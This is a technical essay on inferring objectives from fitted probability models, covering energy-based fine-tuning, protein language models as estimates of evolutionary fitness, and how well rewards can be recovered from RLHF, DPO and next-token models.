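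This is the squared difference between the average features of the model's completions and the average features of real completions, averaged over contexts. The features come from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. Jelassi and colleagues take the copy's internal activations at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth, scale each set to length 1 and join them into one list.

The data usually contain only one real completion per context, so nobody can compute E_data[φ] directly. Jelassi and colleagues therefore compare the model's average features with those of the real completion. This adds a constant to the reported loss, equal to the variance of the real features, so even a perfect model doesn't reach zero. The constant grows with the length of the completion, which accounts for some of the rise in the loss on longer texts.

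To reduce the loss, the model writes several short completions for each context, and each completion ŷ receives the reward

2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the other completions)

The first term rewards similarity to the real completion y, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts. Suppose politeness is the only feature, and 80% of real replies are polite but only 50% of the model's are. A polite reply then earns 2 − 1 = 1 when the real reply is polite and 0 − 1 = −1 when it isn't, which averages 0.6. Impolite replies always earn 0, so the model becomes more polite. Once 80% of its replies are polite, a polite reply also earns 0 on average, and the increase stops. A fixed reward for politeness would keep increasing the share of polite replies towards 100%.

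Jelassi and colleagues compared their method with two others on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Supervised fine-tuning used teacher forcing on example solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewarded a generated program if it passed all its tests. The table shows each method's best results on coding questions.

| Training | Loss on real solutions | Feature-matching loss | Accuracy, most likely token each time | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
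|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the feature match worse than in the original model. A brief stage of supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced the damage, to 0.402, but didn't remove it. We should expect this, because the reward depends only on whether the program works and gives no reason to keep the style, layout or variety of the real solutions. A model's competence at a task is therefore not evidence that it matches the data's statistics.

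Energy-based fine-tuning had the lowest feature-matching loss, which is unsurprising because it trains on that loss. It also had a lower loss on real solutions than supervised fine-tuning, which is more impressive because supervised fine-tuning trains on that loss directly. Its advantage in feature matching also held for completions much longer than the 8 tokens used in training.

The results on other tasks are less consistent. In translation, with a different model of about 1 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning improved next-token prediction on real translations, lowering the loss from 1.870 to 1.782, but worsened the match in the model's own writing, raising the feature-matching loss from 0.637 to 0.690. Reinforcement learning left the feature-matching loss in translation almost unchanged, at 0.641, so the harm it did on coding questions may not be general.

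On raw code without instructions, supervised and energy-based fine-tuning had nearly equal feature-matching losses (0.321 and 0.320), but energy-based fine-tuning was more accurate (54.8% against 50.4%). How well the features match overall therefore can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. Feature networks with random weights also worked only slightly worse than pre-trained ones. I hesitate to infer from the method's success that these particular features capture what makes a solution good.

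### When would matching features mean matching distributions?

Jelassi and colleagues state a richness condition on the features, which is that two distributions with the same feature averages must be identical. If the features meet this condition, a model with zero feature-matching loss (without the added constant) has exactly the data's distribution of completions for every context. They hypothesise that their features come close to satisfying it, but they don't prove this.

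For the customer replies, the features "polite" and "long" don't satisfy the condition alone, but they do together with "polite-and-long". In general, the number of features must be at least the number of possible outputs minus one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible completions of 8 tokens but only thousands of features in the list, so the condition can't hold exactly for arbitrary distributions.

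In special cases, matching the feature averages can still determine what a model writes. Suppose a context has only one real completion and no other completion has the same features. All feature vectors have the same magnitude, and averaging different ones always gives a vector of smaller magnitude. The model can therefore match the real completion's features only by always producing that completion. This might be nearly true of a programming problem with one standard solution. Most customers' questions have many acceptable answers, so two models could match every feature average on them and still write noticeably different replies.

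## Does a better-fitting model give a better estimate of the objective?

Even if a model matched its data's distribution exactly, its log-probability might not be the objective of whatever produced the data. We can seldom check this for customer replies, because nobody has measured what the staff value, but biologists can check it for proteins. They fit models to evolved protein sequences, use each sequence's log-probability as an estimate of its fitness, and compare the estimates with laboratory measurements.

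A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make many altered versions of one protein and measure how well each of them works. The model's score for a mutation is

log p(mutant) − log p(natural sequence)

ProteinGym, a widely used benchmark, collects 217 such data sets. According to *ProtLingo* (2026), they cover activity, binding, expression, stability and the fitness of whole organisms, and in the "zero-shot" test no model trains on the measurements. The benchmark reports a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the laboratory measurements and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. This correlation depends only on ranks, so we don't need to know the temperature.

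### Why frequency could reveal fitness

Suppose mutations are so rare that nearly everyone in a population has the same version of a gene. Each new mutant then dies out or takes over before the next one appears. In the Moran process, a simple model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a single mutant with r times the fitness of the rest takes over a population of N with probability

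(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

Replacing r with 1/r gives the probability of the reverse change, which is smaller by a factor of rᴺ⁻¹. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the population must therefore spend rᴺ⁻¹ times as long with the fitter version. Sella and Hirsh showed in 2005 that several models of evolution settle into an equilibrium of this kind over all possible sequences:

p∞(x) = exp(β·f(x)) / Z

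Here f is the logarithm of fitness, and β increases with population size. In the Moran process β is N − 1, and *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives it as twice the effective population size for the Wright–Fisher process, another standard model. The equilibrium is soft-optimal for f at temperature 1/β. In the Moran process, a version with a 0.1% fitness advantage is 2.72 times as common as its rival in the long run if the population is 1,001, but only 1.11 times as common if it is 101.

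Mutation rates also affect how common each version is. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* multiplies the exponential by the distribution that mutation alone would produce, which acts as a base measure, like the template library in the customer-reply example. If mutations towards the less fit version are three times as common as the reverse, the fitter version in the population of 1,001 is only 0.91 times as common as the less fit one, so ranking the two by log-probability would put the less fit version first.

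### How shared ancestry breaks the link

The equilibrium describes independent populations that have evolved for a very long time, but the species in a sequence database share ancestors. *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) compares evolution to a Markov chain that may not have run long enough since two species separated, a problem the short-run image samplers also had.

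One example is a trait that drifts around its best value. The correlation between two species is exp(−t/2), where t is the total time along the branches that connect them. In simulations, the distribution of the trait didn't approach the equilibrium distribution as the number of species grew, and a second simulated history gave a very different distribution.

In another of their examples, two mutations have no effect on fitness. The first occurs in one lineage, and the second occurs later in a descendant that already has the first. No living species has the second mutation alone. With invented frequencies, the result might look like this:

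| Version | Share of the data | Site-independent model | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

A model that fits these data perfectly gives the third version zero probability, so we would read a harmless protein as infinitely unfit. The site-independent model matches only the frequency of each mutation, and it gives the third version a probability of 12%. It still gives the second mutation a weight of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, when the correct weight is zero, but it is nearer the truth than the data are. The identity that resembles Pythagoras's theorem shows by how much:

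KL(data‖equilibrium) = KL(data‖fit) + KL(fit‖equilibrium)

0.436 = 0.223 + 0.213

The 0.223 is the part of the data that the model did not fit. In this example, that part comes entirely from ancestry, so not fitting it improves the estimate of fitness.

### Why more sequences don't solve the problem

It might seem possible to detect ancestry from the correlations between sequences and then remove it. Weinstein and colleagues prove that sequences alone don't contain enough information to do this. The argument has three steps:

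1. All the sequences come from the present day, so their order in the database carries no information. Statisticians call such data exchangeable.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, an endless supply of exchangeable sequences looks exactly like independent draws from some distribution p₀.
3. Define an alternative log-fitness as log p₀(x)/β. Independent populations at equilibrium under this fitness would produce the same data.

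The third step is the log f trick applied to biology. If two sequences resemble each other and differ from a third, they may have a recent common ancestor, or they may both be near the same fitness peak. As with rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, more observations of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations.

Knowing the family tree helps only if its branches are long enough. If the branches have zero length, every sequence is a copy of the common ancestor, so a million sequences give no more information about fitness than one.

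### When a restricted model does better

The simplest models in this field are exponential families. A site-independent model has a weight for each amino acid at each position and matches the amino acid frequencies at each position. A Potts model adds a weight for each pair of amino acids at each pair of positions and also matches the frequencies of those pairs. For a protein with 100 positions, the first model has 1,900 free weights and the second has nearly 1.8 million more.

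Deep models learn their features instead. EVE is a latent-variable model: its network turns a short list of hidden numbers into probabilities for a whole sequence. Developers train a separate EVE model for each family of related proteins, but a single protein language model on many families at once.

For exponential families, Weinstein and colleagues give a condition under which the fitted model is closer to the equilibrium than the data are. In the family's best approximation to the equilibrium, the largest error in any sequence's log-probability must be smaller than the total variation distance between the fitted model and the data. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the two-mutation example, the error is 0 and the distance is 0.24, so the condition holds. If the family can represent the data exactly, the fitted model is no closer to the equilibrium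 than the data are.

The condition is hard to meet. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so some member of the family must get the log-probability of every sequence right to within 1 nat, even very rare ones. Weinstein and colleagues describe how to extend the theorem to more general conditions, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

A poor fit does not by itself improve a model's estimate of fitness. On data simulated from a Potts model at equilibrium, the site-independent model's errors made its fitness estimates worse, and a more flexible model did better with enough data. Restricting a model helps if the restriction is roughly true of fitness but false of ancestry.

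### Testing the models against the laboratory

To find out which case applies to real proteins, Weinstein and colleagues tested whether existing models predict fitness better than the true distribution of the data would. Since that distribution is unknown, they estimated it with BEAR, a model flexible enough to approach almost any distribution as the data increase. BEAR also gives a range of plausible estimates. They counted a fitted model as better if the probability that it outperformed BEAR's estimate was above 97.5%.

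One task was to predict 37 laboratory assays. The other was to distinguish disease-causing variants from harmless ones in 97 human genes.

| Model | Assays where the model was better | Assays where the data distribution was better | Genes where the model was better | Genes where the data distribution was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site-independent | 35 | 0 | 31 | 5 |
| EVE | 35 | 1 | 46 | 4 |
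| Wavenet (predicts one amino acid at a time) | 36 | 0 | – | – |

At least about half of the genes gave no clear result for either model, probably because most genes have only a few variants with a known effect.

They also gradually relaxed a neural network's restrictions until it was fully flexible. Its fit to the sequences improved, but its predictions of fitness generally got worse. The original network predicted fitness better than the data distribution did on 28 of the 37 assays and worse on 6.

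This is good evidence of a trade-off between fit and fitness on these assays. The claim about what would happen with unlimited data is weaker, because it depends on BEAR. BEAR predicted unseen natural sequences better than Wavenet in 27 of the 37 cases and about equally well in the rest, but many of the laboratory mutants don't occur in nature, and BEAR has much less data to base their scores on. In simulations with few sequences, the test also favoured restricted models too often. Weinstein and colleagues checked for this by adding data until BEAR's scores levelled off, and they remained well below those of the fitted models.

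### Do larger protein language models predict fitness better?

*Protein Language Models*, which introduced a model called AMPLIFY, pointed out that scaling up assumes that sequence databases represent fitness accurately. Results since then suggest that this assumption fails for the usual way of scoring mutations. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three families of models in which the largest are not the best:

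| Model family | Sizes that did better | Sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

In each family, the larger models tend to fit natural sequences better. The blog post *protein lms* (2026) describes the same pattern in ProSST, a model that also uses protein structure. ProSST's fit keeps improving with size, but it predicts fitness best at about 110 million parameters.

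The absolute scores are modest. Hou and colleagues report that a site-independent model, which does little more than count amino acids, reached a mean correlation of about 0.36 on 154 ProteinGym experiments. Giving less weight to near-duplicate sequences, a common correction for ancestry, made almost no difference. *PFMBench* (2025), which compares general-purpose models on ProteinGym, gives a top score of 0.451, for the structure-informed model SaProt with 650 million parameters. The two figures come from somewhat different selections of data, but the gap between counting amino acids and deep learning is clearly not enormous.

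### Why would size hurt?

Weinstein and colleagues would expect this decline, because a larger model fits the data distribution more closely, including the effects of ancestry. They cite a similar result for an earlier language model, ProGen2.

Hou and colleagues partly disagree. They found that language models predict fitness best when they give the natural sequence a moderate likelihood, equivalent to a probability of about 0.3 per amino acid. ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well in this range. Larger models tend to assign higher likelihoods, so more proteins exceed the level at which prediction is best.

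Memorising a protein can make a model's mutation scores less informative. Suppose a protein has one position that tolerates changes and another that doesn't. A model gives the natural amino acid a probability of 0.3 at the tolerant position and 0.8 at the sensitive one, and divides the rest evenly among the other 19. The scores for a mutation are then −2.1 and −4.3, so the sensitive position correctly gets the lower score. A model that has memorised the protein might give the natural amino acid 0.99 at both positions. Both scores are then −7.5 and no longer show which position is more sensitive.

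PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, comes close to this extreme. The 15-billion-parameter ESM2 gives nearly every natural amino acid in it a probability close to 1, while the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, does so for very few. Both models' predictions have correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects on cell growth and on the protein's stability. The 150-million-parameter model reaches 0.55 for growth and 0.46 for stability.

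Hou and colleagues found little or no agreement between the likelihoods that ESM2 and similar models give whole proteins and those from models fitted to a single protein family. The two should agree if larger models are simply better estimates of the data's distribution. Hou and colleagues also compared five models that had the same training data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. For about a tenth of the proteins, these models gave the natural sequence noticeably different probabilities. For the protein Mafg, one model's typical probability per amino acid was about 0.33 and another's was 0.10. Evolution can't explain that difference, since the training data was the same.

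Biologists have sequenced some organisms far more than others, and this unequal sampling also affects a protein's likelihood without changing its fitness. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, in *Protein Language Model Fitness is a Matter of Preference*, traced high likelihoods mainly to related sequences in the training data. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that species identity explains 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein. But Hou and colleagues found that an excess of relatives in the training data didn't cause the drop at high likelihoods, so sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

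Larger models sometimes do better. Hou and colleagues note that they do better on viral proteins, apparently because these are rare in the training data and their likelihoods haven't yet passed the level at which performance peaks. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, the ProGen3 paper, reports that larger models generate working proteins from more families and benefit more from further training on laboratory data.

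Two recent methods suggest that large models contain information about fitness that their raw log-probabilities obscure. *From Likelihood to Fitness* (Pugh et al., 2025) corrects the scores for ancestry and sampling without retraining the model, and the largest models then become the most accurate. *Reverse Distillation* starts from the idea that small models mostly encode features that many proteins share. It separates these features from what a larger model adds, so that the two don't interfere, and the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 then performs best on ProteinGym.

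The competing explanations are partly compatible, because ancestry and sampling distort the distribution that a model is trained to fit, while memorisation and chance distort the fit. The success of the corrections also weakens any general claim that large models are bad at this task. The problem seems to be reading log-probability directly as fitness.

Laboratory assays are imperfect tests too, because evolution didn't select for any particular assay result. The blog post describes a study of protein models in which adding newer training data helped most consistently with assays of whole-organism fitness, the category closest to what evolution selects for. Results in the other categories were flatter or more variable.

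### Copied replies

The same difficulty arises wherever people or organisms copy. A model that fits its data perfectly captures the whole process that produced them, including parts that were not selected for. For example, web text contains quotations, standard phrases and reposts, so a language model's log-probabilities partly reflect which passages people happened to copy.

The link between politeness and length in the customer replies might be an accident of copying, like the link between the two harmless mutations. This could happen if the staff write new replies by editing old ones, and many of the hundred come from a single polite long reply. The model with "polite" and "polite-and-long" fits the replies exactly, which seemed to be evidence that the company values length only in polite replies. But if the link is accidental, the two-feature model could be closer to what the staff value,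 even though it misses the link and fits worse.

Another thousand replies from the same files would only make us more certain that the link exists. To learn whether the staff care about it, we could ask them to choose between long and short versions of new replies that nobody had copied.

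## Can a fine-tuned language model's reward be recovered from its probabilities?

Developers of language models routinely ask people to choose between two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each reply. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that score highly. RLHF provides an unusually good test for methods of inferring objectives, because the developer has the reward model and can compare it with the inferred objective.

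In the best case, the reward can be recovered from the language model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

### What the KL penalty leaves behind

Let π_ref be the language model before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and π the model during training. For a prompt x and a reply y with reward r(x, y), training usually maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of reply on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

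This is the decision problem of the soft-optimal chooser again, with β as the temperature and the reference model as the base measure. Its solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

To check this, solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

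The first term of the reward is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute. The second term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The two models therefore determine the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, but not whether rewards were higher for replies to complaints than for replies to thank-you notes.

Suppose the reference model produces the four kinds of customer reply in their recorded shares. The developer wants longer replies, so they give long ones a reward of 1 and short ones a reward of 0, with β = 0.5. At the optimum, training has multiplied the probability of each kind of long reply by exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39 and then rescaled all four probabilities to sum to 1.

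| Reply | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, long | 0.60 | 0.810 | 1.350 | 0.150 |
| Polite, short | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.183 | −0.850 |
| Impolite, long | 0.10 | 0.135 | 1.350 | 0.150 |
| Impolite, short | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.183 | −0.850 |

The share of long replies rises from 0.70 to 0.945. The share of polite replies also rises, from 0.80 to 0.847, although politeness adds nothing to the reward. It rises because 75% of the reference model's polite replies are long, compared with 50% of its impolite ones.

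If we fitted the two-feature model to the averages alone, before and after training, and multiplied the change in each weight by β, we would get a reward of 1 for length, which is correct, but 0.161 for politeness, which should be 0. The log-ratio avoids this error because it is the same for polite and impolite replies of the same length, and it differs by exactly 1 between long and short replies.

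### Training on choices without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to simplify training. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choices, in which a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference in reward matters, so the term β log Z(x) cancels. If we replace each reward by the implicit reward, the language model itself predicts people's choices, and we can train it by maximum likelihood. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the loss is

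−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it makes training simpler and more stable. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and report that it worked at least as well as existing methods.

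In the example, people whose choices follow the reward for length would prefer a long reply to a short one 73.1% of the time. Before training, π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the model predicts 50%. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward is 1 higher for long replies than for short ones, because the model then predicts 73.1%. With enough comparisons between all four kinds of reply, DPO would end at the same fine-tuned model as reinforcement learning.

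Real preference data often contain only one judgement per pair. If people chose the long reply every time, the data would be separable, and the size of the implicit reward would depend on when training stops. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues argue that the standard RLHF objective favours degenerate, deterministic models and that DPO inherits the problem. They propose losses that treat preferences as evidence about a target distribution.

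Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the log-ratio can represent every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant per prompt. But any two language models that give positive probability to the same texts have a log-ratio, even if they were trained on different books without any reward. The second model is still exactly optimal for that log-ratio as a reward, given the first as its reference, by the log f trick with a base measure. The formula therefore recovers the reward that training maximised only if the model was trained to maximise a reward under this penalty.

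### What the formula needs

Even then, training has to get close to the optimum. Suppose the model stores one adjustable score for each kind of reply, and training takes a single small step from the reference model. The score of reply y changes in proportion to

π_ref(y)·(r(y) − average reward)

The average reward is 0.7, so the changes are 0.18 for polite long replies, −0.14 for polite short ones, 0.03 for impolite long ones and −0.07 for impolite short ones, all multiplied by the step size. Judging by the log-ratio at this point, length is worth 0.32 in a polite reply and only 0.10 in an impolite one, and politeness appears good in long replies and bad in short ones. These patterns arise because common replies receive larger updates. They disappear at the optimum, but some remain in the model if the developer stops training early.

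We also need the right reference model. Somebody who had only the fine-tuned model might assume that all four kinds of reply were equally likely before fine-tuning. They would then infer that politeness was worth 0.347 in a short reply and 0.896 in a long one. They would make a similar mistake if they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before another stage of training, because the log-ratio would combine the effects of both stages. Not knowing β is less serious, because β affects only the scale of the inferred reward and not the order of the replies.

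Even developers can have trouble identifying the reference model. DPO assumes that the replies people compared came from the reference model, but public preference data often come from models that the developer doesn't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute on the preferred replies first.

Finally, training has to cover the replies whose reward we want to recover. If the reference model gives a reply zero probability, so does the optimal fine-tuned model, whatever the reply's reward. More commonly, a reply is possible but never comes up in training. The reward model may give it a definite score, but training has not directly adjusted the language model's probability for it, so the reply's implicit reward depends on how the network generalises.

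### Do implicit rewards generalise?

Tests of this compare implicit rewards with explicit reward models. An explicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same choices with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but it computes its score with a linear layer on the hidden state at the end of the reply, instead of from the reply's probability. Researchers usually measure accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score.

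In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models, each on one of three preference data sets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same data set, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On five other data sets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by at most 7%. They also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or when only the source of the replies changed.

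These losses are modest, but they matter when a developer uses the reward for more training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new pairs of replies, then used the labels for two more rounds of DPO. In automated comparisons with GPT-4's answers, the model's win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies were four sentences expressing agreement, and the rejected ones were four expressing disagreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit rewards still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. Guessing would score 50%, so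 the implicit rewards almost always ranked the disagreeing reply higher.

The simplest case is a one-word reply. Suppose "Yes" is preferred to "No", and training changes only the output weights, leaving the hidden states fixed. The gradient of the loss raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The normalising constant is the same for both words, so it cancels, and no other word's score changes. "Sure" and "Never" therefore have equal implicit rewards throughout training. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen words stays at exactly 50% in this setting. An explicit reward model can do better because it scores the hidden state, which may be similar for "Yes" and "Sure".

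In longer replies, the normalising constants no longer cancel, because the preferred and rejected replies have different words before each position. Raising the probability of a preferred word takes probability from its most likely replacements, which are often the words of a paraphrase. The reverse happens for rejected replies, so their paraphrases become more likely. This explains how accuracy can fall far below 50%.

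Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of reward on general conversation (UltraFeedback) and on mathematics (RewardMATH), using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A change of wording means paraphrases, translations or mathematics answers written in a different form. A change of subject means, for example, training on conversation and testing on code.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
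|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Conversation | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Conversation | Changed subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Changed subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. So they don't fail on all unfamiliar data, although Lin and colleagues' results might suggest that they do. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better.

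They reject one popular explanation, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit model, yet the language model never produced a correct route. A model can give an output a high implicit reward without being likely to produce it, because the implicit reward measures a ratio of probabilities. With β = 0.5, an advantage of 1 in reward needs only a 7.39-fold rise in relative probability, and a route that started at one in a billion would still be almost impossible after that.

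The log-ratio correctly describes, by definition, how training changed the model's probabilities, and training did make the paraphrased agreements relatively less likely. But the paraphrase result shows that it was almost completely wrong as an estimate of what people were rewarding. An auditor could reduce the risk of this error by checking whether several wordings of the same reply receive similar implicit rewards.

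### Can one model's probabilities be enough?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, recover a reward from a single language model, without a reference model. They treat writing as a Markov decision process in which each token is an action and the next state is the text so far plus that token. They show that when training maximises the likelihood of the next token, the model's logits (the scores that go into its softmax layer) solve a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The logits serve as Q, the value of an action including what follows it.

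Subtracting the value of the next state from Q leaves the reward for a single token, which Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward. At temperature 1 it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with that token added. Over a whole reply, the values cancel except for the first, and the total is log π(y|x) + V(x). So the reward of a reply is its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt.

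For the customer replies, this gives polite long replies a reward 1.792 higher than impolite short ones, the same difference as in the three-feature model. The method assumes that whoever wrote the training text was soft-optimal for the reward we want to find. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the conditions of the proof. Web text hardly meets this condition, and Li and colleagues note that a reply that is common in the training data will have a higher reward. As with protein sequences, frequency can reflect copying as well as quality.

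Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward exactly, even from perfect knowledge of the writers' behaviour, but they prove a bound on the error when comparing two replies. Let H be the length of the replies in tokens, and ε the largest error in any token's log-probability, relative to the ideal writer. At temperature 1, the error in the predicted probability that one reply is better than the other is at most Hε/2. For replies of 200 tokens and an ε of 0.01, this limit is 1, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound is useful only if the model is extremely accurate on every token, including rare ones.

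Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. They report that the endogenous reward outperformed methods that use a language model as a judge, and could surpass reward models trained on human preferences. Their framework also covers showing a model a question and an answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. This log-probability is easier to interpret because it reflects the model's judgement of the answer, whereas the log-probability of the answer itself partly depends on how common its wording is.

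A developer could also use a model's own log-probabilities as the reward for further training. But as we saw with description length, a customer-reply model that only maximised log p(y) would always send polite long replies. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" in such rewards. Its correction uses a comparison between a specialist model, fine-tuned on good text from one field, and a generalist model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which derives token rewards from supervised fine-tuning in a similar way, also measures them relative to a baseline. Both comparisons partly serve the same purpose as the reference model in DPO.

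Inverse reinforcement learning can also be part of training itself. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) add a term to maximum likelihood that links the values of successive states, so that training takes account of whole sequences. They suggest the resulting rewards could help combine supervised fine-tuning with learning from preferences.

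### Inferring a reward from toxic and non-toxic text

A log-ratio scores each reply but doesn't show which properties of the reply matter. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to learn a general reward function from the outputs of models whose training reward they knew. They fine-tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They paired non-toxic outputs from each fine-tuned model with toxic outputs from its original version, then trained a linear layer on the original model's hidden states to score the non-toxic output in each pair higher.

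The inferred rewards classified unseen sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the smaller model's RLHF had gone badly, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a way to detect poor RLHF. The low accuracy also fits the condition that training must come near its optimum.

They also used the inferred rewards to train the original models again. The table gives the resulting toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts.

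| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After RLHF with the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| After RLHF with a reward inferred from poor RLHF | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For both sizes, a well-inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the true one. But this is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because choosing pairs that differ in toxicity already gives the method the information that toxicity matters. Suppose training had rewarded only length in the customer replies, and we paired polite replies from the fine-tuned model with impolite ones from the reference model. Politeness would separate every pair, while length would favour the fine-tuned model's reply in only 48% of them, so we would probably conclude that training had rewarded politeness.

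The larger model's results support the same conclusion. RLHF lowered its toxicity by only about 1.5 percentage points, so its behaviour contained little evidence of the reward. Yet its inferred reward classified toxicity better than the smaller model's did, probably because the larger model's hidden states represent toxicity better. A fairer test would pair unselected outputs from before and after training and check whether toxicity emerged as the difference between them.

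Joselowitz and colleagues also saw directly that inferred rewards are ambiguous. They saved the reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these functions classified toxicity about equally well but gave sentences very different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used.

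### Explaining a reward that the developer already has

Another approach describes a reward in ordinary language. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco, which approximates a reward by a short list of objectives such as "increase response length and verbosity", each with a weight. It uses the reward's scores and a series of checkpoints, copies of the language model saved during training. Like the texture procedure of Zhu and colleagues, it is greedy, meaning that it adds one feature at a time:

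1. Predict the reward from the objectives found so far, and select prompts where the predictions are worst on average across the checkpoints.
2. Show another language model how the replies to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the main trend. Its answers are the candidate objectives.
3. Score replies on each candidate with a language model acting as a judge, and choose the candidate that most reduces the error in predicting the reward.
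4. Check that a panel of judge models agrees with these scores and that the candidate's average score follows a simple curve over the course of training.
5. Keep the candidate if it passes both checks, and repeat until the list reaches a chosen length.

Access to the reward is essential in the third step. In the customer example, length and politeness both rise during training, so a description of trends would include both. The reward's scores distinguish them, because once "long" is on the list, it predicts the reward perfectly and "polite" can't reduce the error further. But the language model that proposes candidates must still propose length. If it proposed only politeness, a regression on the reference model's replies would give politeness a weight of 0.25, because polite replies are long more often than other replies.

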